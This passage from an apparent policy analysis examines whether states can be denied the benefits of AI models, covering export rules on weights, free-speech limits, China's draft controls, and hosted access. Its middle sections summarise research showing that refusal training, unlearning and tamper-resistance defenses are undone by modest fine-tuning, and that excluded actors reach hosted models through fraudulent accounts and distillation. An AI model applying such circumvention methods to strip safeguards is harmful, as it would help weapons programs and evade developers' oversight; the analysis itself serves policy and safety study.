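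BIS left published weights out of the rule. Morrison Foerster attributes the omission to the smaller computational size of open models, while National Law Review cites the EAR's existing exclusion for published software and technology. If size had been the only reason, the exemption would have become harder to defend once developers published models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The exclusion for published material has no size limit, so BIS would have had to change the regulations to reach such models.

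WilmerHale explains that the rule also did not control closed weights that were less powerful than the most powerful published ones, with power judged by the number of training operations. Suppose BIS controlled the export of a company's closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. If another developer then published a model trained with 3 × 10^26, the company could export its weights to China without a licence under this category, because China could already get a model that counted as more powerful.

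This is a form of marginal-risk reasoning, and guarding a file does achieve little when a better one is free. But the number of training operations is a poor measure of uplift to a weapons program. A small closed model trained on unpublished nuclear or biological data could be far more useful to such a program than a huge general one, and this test would have left its weights uncontrolled.

A closed model derived from published weights was also exempt if the additional training was small enough. WilmerHale puts the limit at 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher. National Law Review gives 2.5 × 10^25, or 25% of the operations used for the most advanced open-weight model. Under either figure, a company could have fine-tuned Llama for a few days on a handful of chips and exported the result without restriction under 4E091.

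### What remains after the rescission

The rule on weights never took practical effect. Companies did not have to comply until May 15, 2025, and two days earlier the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally removed most of it, including category 4E091, on November 19, 2026.

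BIS kept two parts of the old framework: a licence exception for companies that manufacture advanced computing equipment, and the worldwide reach of a rule that subjects certain foreign-made chips to US export law because of the American technology behind them. Both concern hardware, and the rest of the November 2026 rule also deals with chips and remote access to them.

The United States therefore no longer has a standing export category for the weights of general-purpose models. Unpublished weights can still fall under general rules about forbidden recipients and weapons-related uses, and the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, that letter reportedly relied on the EAR's controls on military-intelligence uses.

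Rescinding the Diffusion Rule changed almost nothing for published weights. The rule did not cover them, and the exclusion in section 734.7 is older than the rule and does not depend on it.

### Could a government forbid publication?

Congress or BIS could try to close the gap by requiring permission before a developer publishes weights. Section 734.7 already has two exceptions that keep published material subject to the EAR. One covers some encryption software, unless its source code meets separate conditions. The other covers computer files posted online that a machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make a firearm or its frame. BIS could add a similar exception for the weights of dangerous models.

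In the United States, an export law restricting published weights would probably be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The nearest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes. Philip Karn, an engineer, asked for permission to export a cryptography textbook and a disk containing the source code printed in it. Officials let him export the book but not the disk. Karn sued, and a federal judge sided with the government in 1996.

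Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had more success. He sued after officials told him that he needed a licence to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, and that the licensing system was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, and this one gave officials nearly unlimited discretion, without firm deadlines or proper court review.

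The precedent is weaker than its reputation. The full appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, but the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the court could decide. In a similar case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left open whether the export rules were lawful. It also said that judges should consider what the code can do when it runs. The Supreme Court never ruled on the question.

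Weights are harder to defend as free speech than source code, which people write and read. A training algorithm produces weights, and nobody can read an argument or a method off a list of 117 billion numbers. The panel in Bernstein's case limited its reasoning to source code and declined to rule on object code, the version of a program that only a machine can follow. The government would argue that weights resemble object code. A developer could reply that researchers publish weights, like datasets, so that others can examine and build on their work.

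The government would also have a stronger justification than it had in the 1990s if the ban covered only models that tests had shown to help build weapons of mass destruction. The 1990s rules restricted encryption, which protects ordinary people's messages and bank accounts and harmed national security only indirectly. A narrow rule with short deadlines and quick access to a judge would avoid much of what the panel objected to in Bernstein's case. A licence requirement for all large models would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge.

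In March 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author had used unclassified sources. The government invoked the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapon design regardless of who produces it. It dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and no higher court ruled on whether the order was lawful. The case suggests that a judge may block publication in advance when the subject is weapons of mass destruction, and that such an order loses its purpose once anyone else publishes the same information.

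Governments without a First Amendment have more freedom to act. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the proposal would prohibit exports of 14 of them and require a licence for the other 26. The ministries also ordered companies to start registering exports of these technologies immediately, while the list was still a draft.

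According to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, 23 of the 40 technologies concern AI. The draft would cover models that meet certain technical thresholds, including 10^26 training operations, two trillion weights and a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. China's commerce ministry said access to certain AI services through websites and APIs would remain unrestricted. But the Chinese ministries might restrict the release of weights abroad. This is nearly the reverse of the Diffusion Rule, under which BIS exempted published weights and controlled closed ones.

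It is less clear whether the draft would treat putting weights on a public website as an export. ChinaTalk says that registration applies when a company licenses Chinese technology abroad, among other cases. A licence offered to everyone in the world seems to fit that description, but the ministries could decide otherwise.

### Who loses when publication is forbidden

A ban on publication affects allies as well as rivals. If the US government stopped a company from publishing a model, British and Japanese laboratories would lose the public copy along with Chinese and Russian ones. So would American universities and small firms that could not afford to train a similar model.

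The government could then let the company send unpublished copies to approved users in friendly countries, as the Diffusion Rule would have allowed for closed weights. The ban would apply equally to all states, and the government would use export licences to choose between them. But the model would no longer be open-weight, and its weights could leak from any approved recipient, as the first Llama's did.

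Among allies, a ban would mostly hurt civilian users, who have the least to do with the weapons programs it is aimed at. An allied army could still run a licensed copy of the model on secret material, but a start-up in Lisbon could not change the model and publish its own version.

### Where export law can still reach

Khawam argued in September 2026 that export controls can still reduce the risks after developers lose control of published weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint here is a stage at which something a foreign program needs must be handled by someone the law can punish.

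Controls can still distinguish between countries when they apply to transfers of unpublished weights, access to hosted models, supplies of advanced chips, or expert help. Under section 744.6 of the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), Americans need permission to support certain foreign weapons programs, even when the items involved are not subject to the regulations. An American engineer who knowingly fine-tuned Llama for such a program without permission could therefore break the law, even though anyone could download the weights. The rule depends on what the engineer knows about the client, so it does not cover a developer that simply publishes weights for anyone to download.

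Many critics of export controls on open models would agree with Khawam that published weights are out of reach. They object to earlier controls that would stop or limit publication. According to the Just Security analysis that warned of identity checks, such controls would also stifle American innovation without effectively reducing the risk from abroad, and would do little about misuse at home. Another Just Security analysis argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably would not slow China, and that governments and universities that cannot afford to build their own models would turn to Chinese ones. ICLE, a policy institute that favors light regulation, wants officials to keep a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely, and to abandon ineffective export controls.

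These arguments are persuasive against a general ban because they concern the whole market for open models. They are less persuasive against a rule withholding one unusual model. Suppose a developer found that its new model could help a state laboratory overcome a real obstacle in weapons design, and no published model came close. Withholding the weights would deny that help to foreign programs for a while and leave the rest of the open market unchanged. The critics could still argue that officials would not keep such a rule narrow, and the broad wording of the June 2026 order to Anthropic gives them some support.

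An article in Tech Policy Press takes a position between these two. It calls a ban on open models, foreign or domestic, a "terrible idea", but argues that their developers should have to reduce the risks to acceptable levels like everyone else. Such a duty applies before publication and does not require anyone to sort users by country. A developer that removed a dangerous capability to comply would remove it for all states.

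So far the US government has chosen not to restrict the publication of weights. In 2024 NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended that the government monitor the risks, according to Public Knowledge, an advocacy group. In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary system for reviewing new AI models but did not publish the details. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported that the system apparently does not cover open-weight models.

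## Can a model be altered before release so that only some states gain from it?

Neither a licence nor US export law keeps published weights out of a foreign weapons laboratory, so a developer might try to build the restriction into the weights. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests or lose specific knowledge, make the weights resist later changes, or leave dangerous material out of the training data. The developer takes any of these steps before release, and every state gets the same file. How much a state can do with it depends on that state's data, staff and computers, regardless of its alliances.

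### Refusal and unlearning

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it dangerous requests paired with refusals until a refusal becomes its most likely reply. This training leaves most of what the model learned earlier about pathogens or explosives in the weights, so someone who removes the refusal doesn't have to teach the model the science.

Unlearning is further training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them from one layer to the next. A common unlearning method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), retrains the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces activations close to a random list, while other text produces much the same activations as before. The later layers then receive little useful information about the unwanted subject, so the model answers questions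 on it poorly.

O'Brien and colleagues tested a related method, circuit breaking, on a model that had learned some biology relevant to weapons. The model then did badly on questions about that biology, but fine-tuning it on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the protection. That text could hardly have taught the model the answers, so most of the knowledge must have survived in the weights.

This fragility is typical. Casper and colleagues report that even the best protections added after the main training fail after several hundred steps of fine-tuning when outside researchers attack them. A step is one small update to the weights, and a user with a rented graphics processor can run several hundred in an afternoon.

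### Training a model to resist alteration

Some researchers try to protect a model by simulating, during training, someone fine-tuning it on harmful examples. They adjust the weights so that this fine-tuning makes little progress. Others let the fine-tuning succeed but alter the model so that learning to give harmful answers should make it bad at everything.

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed fifteen defenses of these kinds and tested six of them on four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each protected model at three training speeds, each time making three passes through 9,000 harmful requests and answers. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release. On Llama 3.1 at the fastest speed, the six protected models ended up almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

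One of the defenses kept harmful answers rare on one model throughout the test, and in several runs the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability. Even so, Zloczower and colleagues argue that the developer is at a structural disadvantage, because it must choose a defense before release, while the user decides afterwards how long to train. They deliberately kept their attack simple and varied little besides its length. A weapons program could also change the data and the training method, and it would have no reason to stop after three passes.

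Developers' claims about such defenses are also hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing open-weight models under nine kinds of alteration, reports that researchers' use of different attacks, assumptions and measures has led to a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation".

### Leaving the material out of the training data

Data filtering removes dangerous text from a model's training data before training begins. The most thorough public test on a general language model is still the one O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model. For the others, they drew up a list of technical terms from about 24,000 biology documents and searched the training text for them. Their stricter filter removed any document containing at least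 two of the terms, which came to 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a later stage that used higher-quality text. In a looser version, they used a small classifier to restore some of the flagged documents from the later stage.

The researchers tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They first had to fix the test, because a model could score 46% by always picking the longest answer. On a version that made models rate each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

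O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had left out, over 10,000 steps. They describe the models as resisting this much training, more than ten times what protections added after training could withstand. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues instead treat the same figure as roughly the amount needed to restore the lost performance. They estimate that one such run takes about ten hours on a single Nvidia H200 chip and costs around $50, provided the user already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very much, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands.

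Rathi and Radford (2026) later tried to strengthen filtering in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, because an article about farming may contain one useful sentence about disease. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, too few to show dangerous abilities, so they filtered out medical knowledge as a stand-in. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

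The ratio of seven thousand describes how little medicine the model learned in training. Once the weights are public, the relevant measure is how much medical text it takes to teach the model medicine later. The model with words removed needed 13 times as much as one treated with RMU, a real improvement over a weak starting point.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out. They then measured how much medical text the model had to be trained on to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. For a model with about a billion weights, this took 100,000 tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after filtering with suppression. If a token is three-quarters of a word and a paper has 5,000 words,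 those amounts are about 15 papers and about 300, which is still a small collection for any research institute. At that point, the suppressed model still did worse on medical exam questions than the unfiltered one.

Filtering has held up less well in specialized biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of prose. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights and left out proteins from viruses. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, although a single family of viruses accounted for about three-quarters of the measured decline in the largest model. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the performance and cost at most about $80 in computing. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes a similar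 result for Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had left many viruses out of its training data. After less than an hour of fine-tuning on one chip, the model could also predict the sequences of a related species that was missing from the fine-tuning data.

It is unclear whether the effects of filtering last longer in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that as models grew, restoring the missing subject took a smaller share of the original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for predicting protein sequences. The largest model in any of these filtering experiments had about 7 billion weights, roughly a seventeenth as many as gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues cite a test on gpt-oss in which one form of filtering was ineffective, so the results may depend heavily on how a developer does the filtering.

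### What changes when the adversary is a government

O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle to undoing a filter may be finding good text to train on, since computing is so cheap. The question set they used and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000, according to their creators. Material that would help build a weapon should be harder to collect, because the people assembling it need to know what is correct and relevant. That difficulty could stop an amateur, but $200,000 is a small expense for a state program, and its staff may already have the documents.

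A state may not need to fine-tune a filtered model if it can give the model relevant documents. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from biology papers and gave the models the abstract containing the answer along with each question. The filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one, because filtering had removed facts without making them worse at reading. Circuit breaking interfered with reading about the subject, and adding it to a filtered model gave better protection overall. But no combination the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together.

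For a government, removing a refusal and restoring missing knowledge differ in more than cost. Suppose a weapons program's chemists don't know an obscure production technique. If the model learned the technique in training but was also trained to refuse to explain it, the chemists can remove the refusal and learn it from the model. If the developer filtered the technique out of the training data, they have to find it elsewhere before they can teach it to the model, and by then they no longer need the model to tell them. Filtering can therefore keep even a rich state from learning something from the model, which refusal training cannot.

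Removing a subject from a model's training data withholds less from a state that can find the material elsewhere. Developers collect most of their training text from public sources, which governments can also read. A weapons program may therefore lose mostly convenience, because its specialists would have to find the right papers themselves and might overlook some that a better-informed model would have pointed to. Casper and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has directly tested how far a large model that has to search for a subject falls behind one that learned it in training.

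Filtering also does little to prevent the help a state program is most likely to want, such as debugging a simulation code. That help draws on programming, mathematics and engineering, which a developer cannot filter out without ruining the model for everyone else. Casper and colleagues raise the same problem for computer security, where attackers and defenders rely on much the same skills.

These protections therefore hinder novices most and rich states least, whether those states are allies or adversaries. A filter might bring a model under the developer's novice limit while hardly changing how much it helps a government laboratory, so better filtering could make a state-program threshold matter more often.

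### Weights that need a key or an approved machine

To favor some states, a developer has to give them something that the others lack, such as a secret phrase. The developer could train a model to show a certain skill only when the phrase appears in the prompt, and tell the phrase to its allies. But everyone's copy would contain the skill, and O'Brien and colleagues note that a little fine-tuning is particularly effective at bringing out abilities that a model has but does not display.

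Encrypting the file is stronger, because the weights are useless without the key. But once an ally decrypted the file to run the model, there would be an unlocked copy on its computers. A dishonest employee or a foreign intelligence service could steal that copy and use it without the key.

Homomorphic encryption could avoid this, since it lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Casper and colleagues describe a scheme in which the developer releases only an encrypted model and is the only one who can encrypt questions for it. Users could hold the file, but they would need the developer to encrypt every question, and the developer could refuse some users. Existing systems are practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, and gpt-oss-120b has over a thousand times as many.

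Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips, which will run only certified models. A developer might certify machines in London and Tokyo but none in Beijing. An allied defense ministry could then keep its secret material on its own premises, which it could not do with a hosted model. But every user would need specialized equipment, and Casper and colleagues expect the method to be useful in niche applications at best. An adversary could also try to steal an approved machine or buy one through a middleman. If its engineers extracted the weights, they could run the model on any suitable computer.

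A developer could also publish most of a model's layers and keep the rest on its own server, so that everyone would have to connect to the server to use the model. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part when it is a small portion of a small model. Researchers do not yet know how much harder reconstruction becomes as the model and the hidden portion grow.

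In all of these designs except the secret phrase, whoever hands out keys, certifies chips or runs the server must decide who gets access. Casper and colleagues discuss encrypted, hardware-locked and split models as temporary stages on the way to a full release, during which a developer can watch for problems and change its plans. They do not count these models as open-weight releases in the usual sense, because users cannot run the full model on their own.

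In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel suggest that developers of the most advanced systems might take the simpler step of giving the weights only to verified users for approved purposes, much as some medical databases restrict access. This has the same limits as licensed exports of unpublished weights, because the model would not be public and any recipient could leak it, as happened with the first Llama.

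If a single key or unlocked copy leaks, the developer can no longer control which states benefit from the model. Such a leak could do more harm than an ordinary open release, because the developer may have left dangerous knowledge in the model, assuming that only trusted governments would run it. The developer could put a hidden mark in each recipient's copy to trace the source of a leak, which might make recipients more careful.

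### Publishing one version and hosting another

A developer can partly limit the gain to states it approves by publishing a filtered model for everyone and keeping a fuller version on controlled servers for those governments. An allied biodefense laboratory could then ask the fuller model about a dangerous virus, while a hostile weapons institute would have only the filtered model and whatever documents it could give it.

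Training two large models from scratch would be expensive, but there are cheaper ways to produce two versions. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues (2025) describe selective gradient masking, which steers what a model learns from dangerous text into a designated set of weights. The developer can delete those weights before publishing the model and keep the complete version for itself. When the researchers tested the method on Wikipedia by removing knowledge of biology, the model kept more of its other abilities than it did when data filtering removed the same amount. The method requires some extra computing. Maiwald and colleagues point out that such methods yield two models from one training run, and that a developer could offer the fuller one only to trusted users.

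A host could also keep the filtered weights and supply sensitive information separately. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that providers of hosted models could connect them to databases of sensitive research only for trusted users. Filtering does not stop a model from using documents it is given, a weakness that would help the developer here. The developer would need only one set of weights, and it could cut off database access for a government it no longer trusted. An adversary could connect the published model to its own database, so the ally's advantage would be limited to the documents the adversary did not have.

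With either method, the developer can favor one state over another only through the hosted service, not through the published weights. If it approves Britain and refuses Iran, both countries can still download the filtered model, fine-tune it and give it their own documents. Britain also gets access to the fuller model or the library, but this advantage lasts only while the developer keeps them secure. Even if the fuller model's weights never leak, a careless or disloyal British user could save its replies, and someone else could use them to fine-tune the public version.

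Much of the harm would fall on civilian scientists. A filter broad enough to remove dangerous biology also removes harmless biology, and Glarou and Jaggi found that suppressing medicine made their models noticeably worse at general biology questions. A university in Kenya or Brazil that relied on the public version would get a weaker research tool. It might not qualify for the fuller version, because the developer would choose which governments get access for reasons that have little to do with civilian research, such as work on malaria.

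Offering allies a better version also does not reduce the filtered model's uplift to a hostile state, which may still exceed the developer's state-program threshold. The filtering experiments provide only indirect evidence of that uplift, because the researchers used small models and harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge.

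## Do hosted models let a developer choose between states?

A developer that hosts a fuller model for approved governments has to know who is using it. Anthropic set up a similar arrangement on June 9, 2026, although it had published no weights. It released one underlying model in two hosted forms. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against cybersecurity misuse and was open to the public. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to members of Project Glasswing, a program in which selected organizations use the model to find and fix software flaws. Three days later the US government told Anthropic to keep both models from foreigners, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone.

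Despite the shutdown, a host may still be better able to choose between states than a developer that publishes its weights. The government had asked for something much harder than refusing an adversary, and it allowed almost no time.

### An order to exclude every foreigner

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that such a letter lets BIS tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS does not have to publish a rule first. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that these letters do not necessarily go through the same interagency review as licence applications.

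Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence to send either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text Newstimes (2026) carried from Bloomberg. US export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. They treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Under the order, letting a French engineer in San Francisco use either model counted as exporting it to France, even if the engineer worked for Anthropic.

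Lutnick's order shut out Britain and Japan as well as adversaries, but his stated worry was much narrower. According to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, published by iTnews, he cited an unacceptable risk that the models would end up with military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. The regulation he relied on deals with such users in a short list of countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use those grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

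The evidence behind the worry is still unclear. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. If so, keeping Chinese intelligence officers away from Fable 5 would have denied them little on that task, though they might still have gained from the model's other abilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding. In a letter published in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding and whether unrestricted open-weight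 models had the same capability.

### Why Anthropic switched off its own customers

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic said it could not reliably verify nationality in real time, and both models stayed offline for 18 days.

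A host usually knows a customer's email address, payment details and apparent location. It can use these to try to block a country, but they don't reveal anyone's citizenship. Many users never log in to the host's service. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that an order like this may also reach models built into other companies' tools. If an American software firm builds a coding assistant on Fable 5 and sells it to a bank, Anthropic sees a programmer's question as a request from the software firm's account. To apply a nationality rule, Anthropic would need the bank to check the programmer's nationality and the software firm to pass on the result. An automated agent may send requests with nobody logged in.

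Banks check identity documents before they open accounts, and American defense contractors already keep foreign staff away from controlled files. A host could build similar checks with some months of preparation, but it would lose customers who didn't want to hand over a passport. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described a trade-off for AI companies between preventing misuse and making their products easy to use. Anthropic could not have checked all of Fable 5's users in an evening, since it said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

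Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that shutting the models down may also have served a political purpose, so Anthropic might have had reasons beyond feasibility. Even if Anthropic's account is complete, the shutdown is evidence only about a host that had no nationality checks in place and had to exclude almost the whole world at once. A host that wanted to refuse a few governments' weapons institutes would have an easier task and could prepare for it.

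### Choosing organizations instead of people

Shortly before the order, the White House asked Anthropic to revoke Mythos access for SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, and Anthropic complied immediately, according to Tom's Hardware. SK Telecom was a named organization in a small program, so Anthropic could cut it off without having to work out who was behind an account.

Deciding whether to exclude SK Telecom was harder than excluding it. South Korea is an American ally, and SK Telecom had only seven employees in China and about $1.9 million in Chinese revenue in 2024. The concern was its parent, SK Group, whose affiliates have extensive interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. The carrier would have passed a check based on its country but might have failed one based on its ownership.

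Accounts differ on how much this case contributed to the June 12 order. The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* cites a *Washington Post* report that relied on officials. According to that report, the government had approved a list of 111 organizations, and it began considering export controls after Anthropic added about 50 more and was slow to name them. Semafor reported fears that a China-linked group had obtained access to Mythos. AInauten's *China may have accessed Mythos* stresses that nobody has confirmed that access, and that Anthropic says China did not come up in its talks with the government about the controls.

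On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved users. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as exempting the listed organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement. Access now depended on a user's employer rather than nationality. A Brazilian analyst at an approved American company could use the model, but a British government laboratory could not. Lutnick also kept the right to change the list at any time.

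Allies therefore had less access than foreigners who worked for certain American firms. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the order entirely. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 worldwide the next day and continued to discuss with the government which foreign partners could have Mythos 5. According to Spencer Fane, the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic's published commitments covered testing, safeguards and sharing information with the government, but not nationality checks. A second order with the same wording and deadline could therefore well lead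 to the same shutdown.

The government's power to issue the order is also unsettled. Nobody abroad received the weights; foreign users sent questions to Anthropic's servers and got answers back. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS concluded that remote access to software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. A customer with employees in Canada sued over the order on June 23. A ruling against the government would limit its power to make a host exclude foreigners, but a host could still turn customers away under its own terms.

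### Using someone else's account

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) alleges that, despite this restriction, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, all Chinese developers, had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some of the access came from resellers, and one of their networks ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time.

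The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. Anthropic says it identified the campaigns from patterns across many accounts and traced each one to a particular company with high confidence. Outsiders cannot fully check this attribution, and Anthropic both competes with the accused companies and advocates export controls against China.

US officials later made similar accusations. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies in a joint advisory. Defense One's *China is trying to steal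 US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware. TechRadar reports that the Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations of this kind and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights".

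The accused companies allegedly wanted enough answers to train their own models, but a weapons program might need far fewer. Its engineers could ask a few dozen questions about a simulation through an account that a front company had opened in a third country, and a host looking for mass extraction might not notice anything unusual.

An excluded state that gets in under a false name still uses the hosted model with its filters on and meets the same refusals as every other customer. Safeguards that apply to everyone therefore limit the damage when identity checks fail. This protection is weaker for a version like Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards because the host trusts the people using it. A host offering such a version has more reason to keep its customer list short and find out who owns each customer.

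### Training another model on the answers

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and fine-tunes a weaker model on the replies. The method is common and often legitimate, and developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Vicuna, which its makers fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations, was an early and inexpensive example.

An excluded state that gets temporary access to a hosted model can use distillation to train its own model on the answers, and it can keep that model permanently. The host can close the accounts, but it cannot take back the answers, and the new model runs on machines the host does not control. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

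According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios said that those distilling American models could not replicate their full capabilities and instead made similar models to sell more cheaply. Just Security adds that the gain from a given campaign is hard to measure from outside and probably varies with the capability and the developer's skill. In a more alarming assessment, quoted by CyberScoop, the three agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy.

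A distilled model learns only from the host model's replies. If filters block questions about nerve agents, the new model can learn little about them from those replies. Anthropic says the campaigns targeted reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, which its filters mostly aren't designed to block. But those general skills are also what a state program is most likely to want. Anthropic also says a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If its developer then publishes the weights, a capability that the host tried to deny to one country becomes available to every country.

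### Stealing the weights

A state that steals a hosted model's weights can run the whole model without the host's filters or logs. For that state, theft is as good as an open release, and perhaps better, because rival states don't automatically get a copy and the owner may not notice.

There is little public evidence that anyone has stolen weights from a leading developer, although much of the coverage of distillation uses the word "steal". The April memo and the September advisory mainly describe companies querying hosted models under false pretenses, not copying files from the developers' servers. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Mahmood treated distillation and conventional espionage as separate threats and warned that Chinese companies and state-backed operatives were becoming more aggressive.

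Insiders have taken other protected AI material. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers while he had undisclosed ties to Chinese technology companies. The files were not model weights, but an employee with access to weights could attempt something similar. A developer can reduce this risk by letting fewer people and machines handle the weights, but each copy it places in an allied government's data center adds more of both.

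### How much a host can deny

A host can choose between states only partially, because some of the people it refuses will come back under other names. Refusing access also has drawbacks, some of which fall on allies. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the June shutdown taught other governments that depending on American AI is a risk, and they note that a Chinese developer released an open-weight model the next day. A host can also revoke access it has already granted. This helps a developer that has admitted the wrong customer, but it also means an ally can lose access overnight because Washington has changed its mind.

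A developer that hosts its model keeps some power to choose which states can use it, while one that publishes the weights can no longer do so through the model itself. How useful that power is depends on how much help a weapons program needs. If a few dozen answers would get the program past an obstacle, one undetected account is enough, and the developer should plan as though the adversary had access. If the program needs the model every day for a year, repeatedly losing its accounts could slow it down considerably.

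## What can still be denied to a state that already has the weights?

A weapons institute that has downloaded a model still needs computers to run it, specialists to judge its answers, laboratories, materials and a way to test what it builds. Other governments can restrict some of these by country, but the restrictions vary widely in strength. Enough computing power to run one copy of a model is fairly easy to find, while fissile material is very hard to obtain.

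### The chips needed to run a copy

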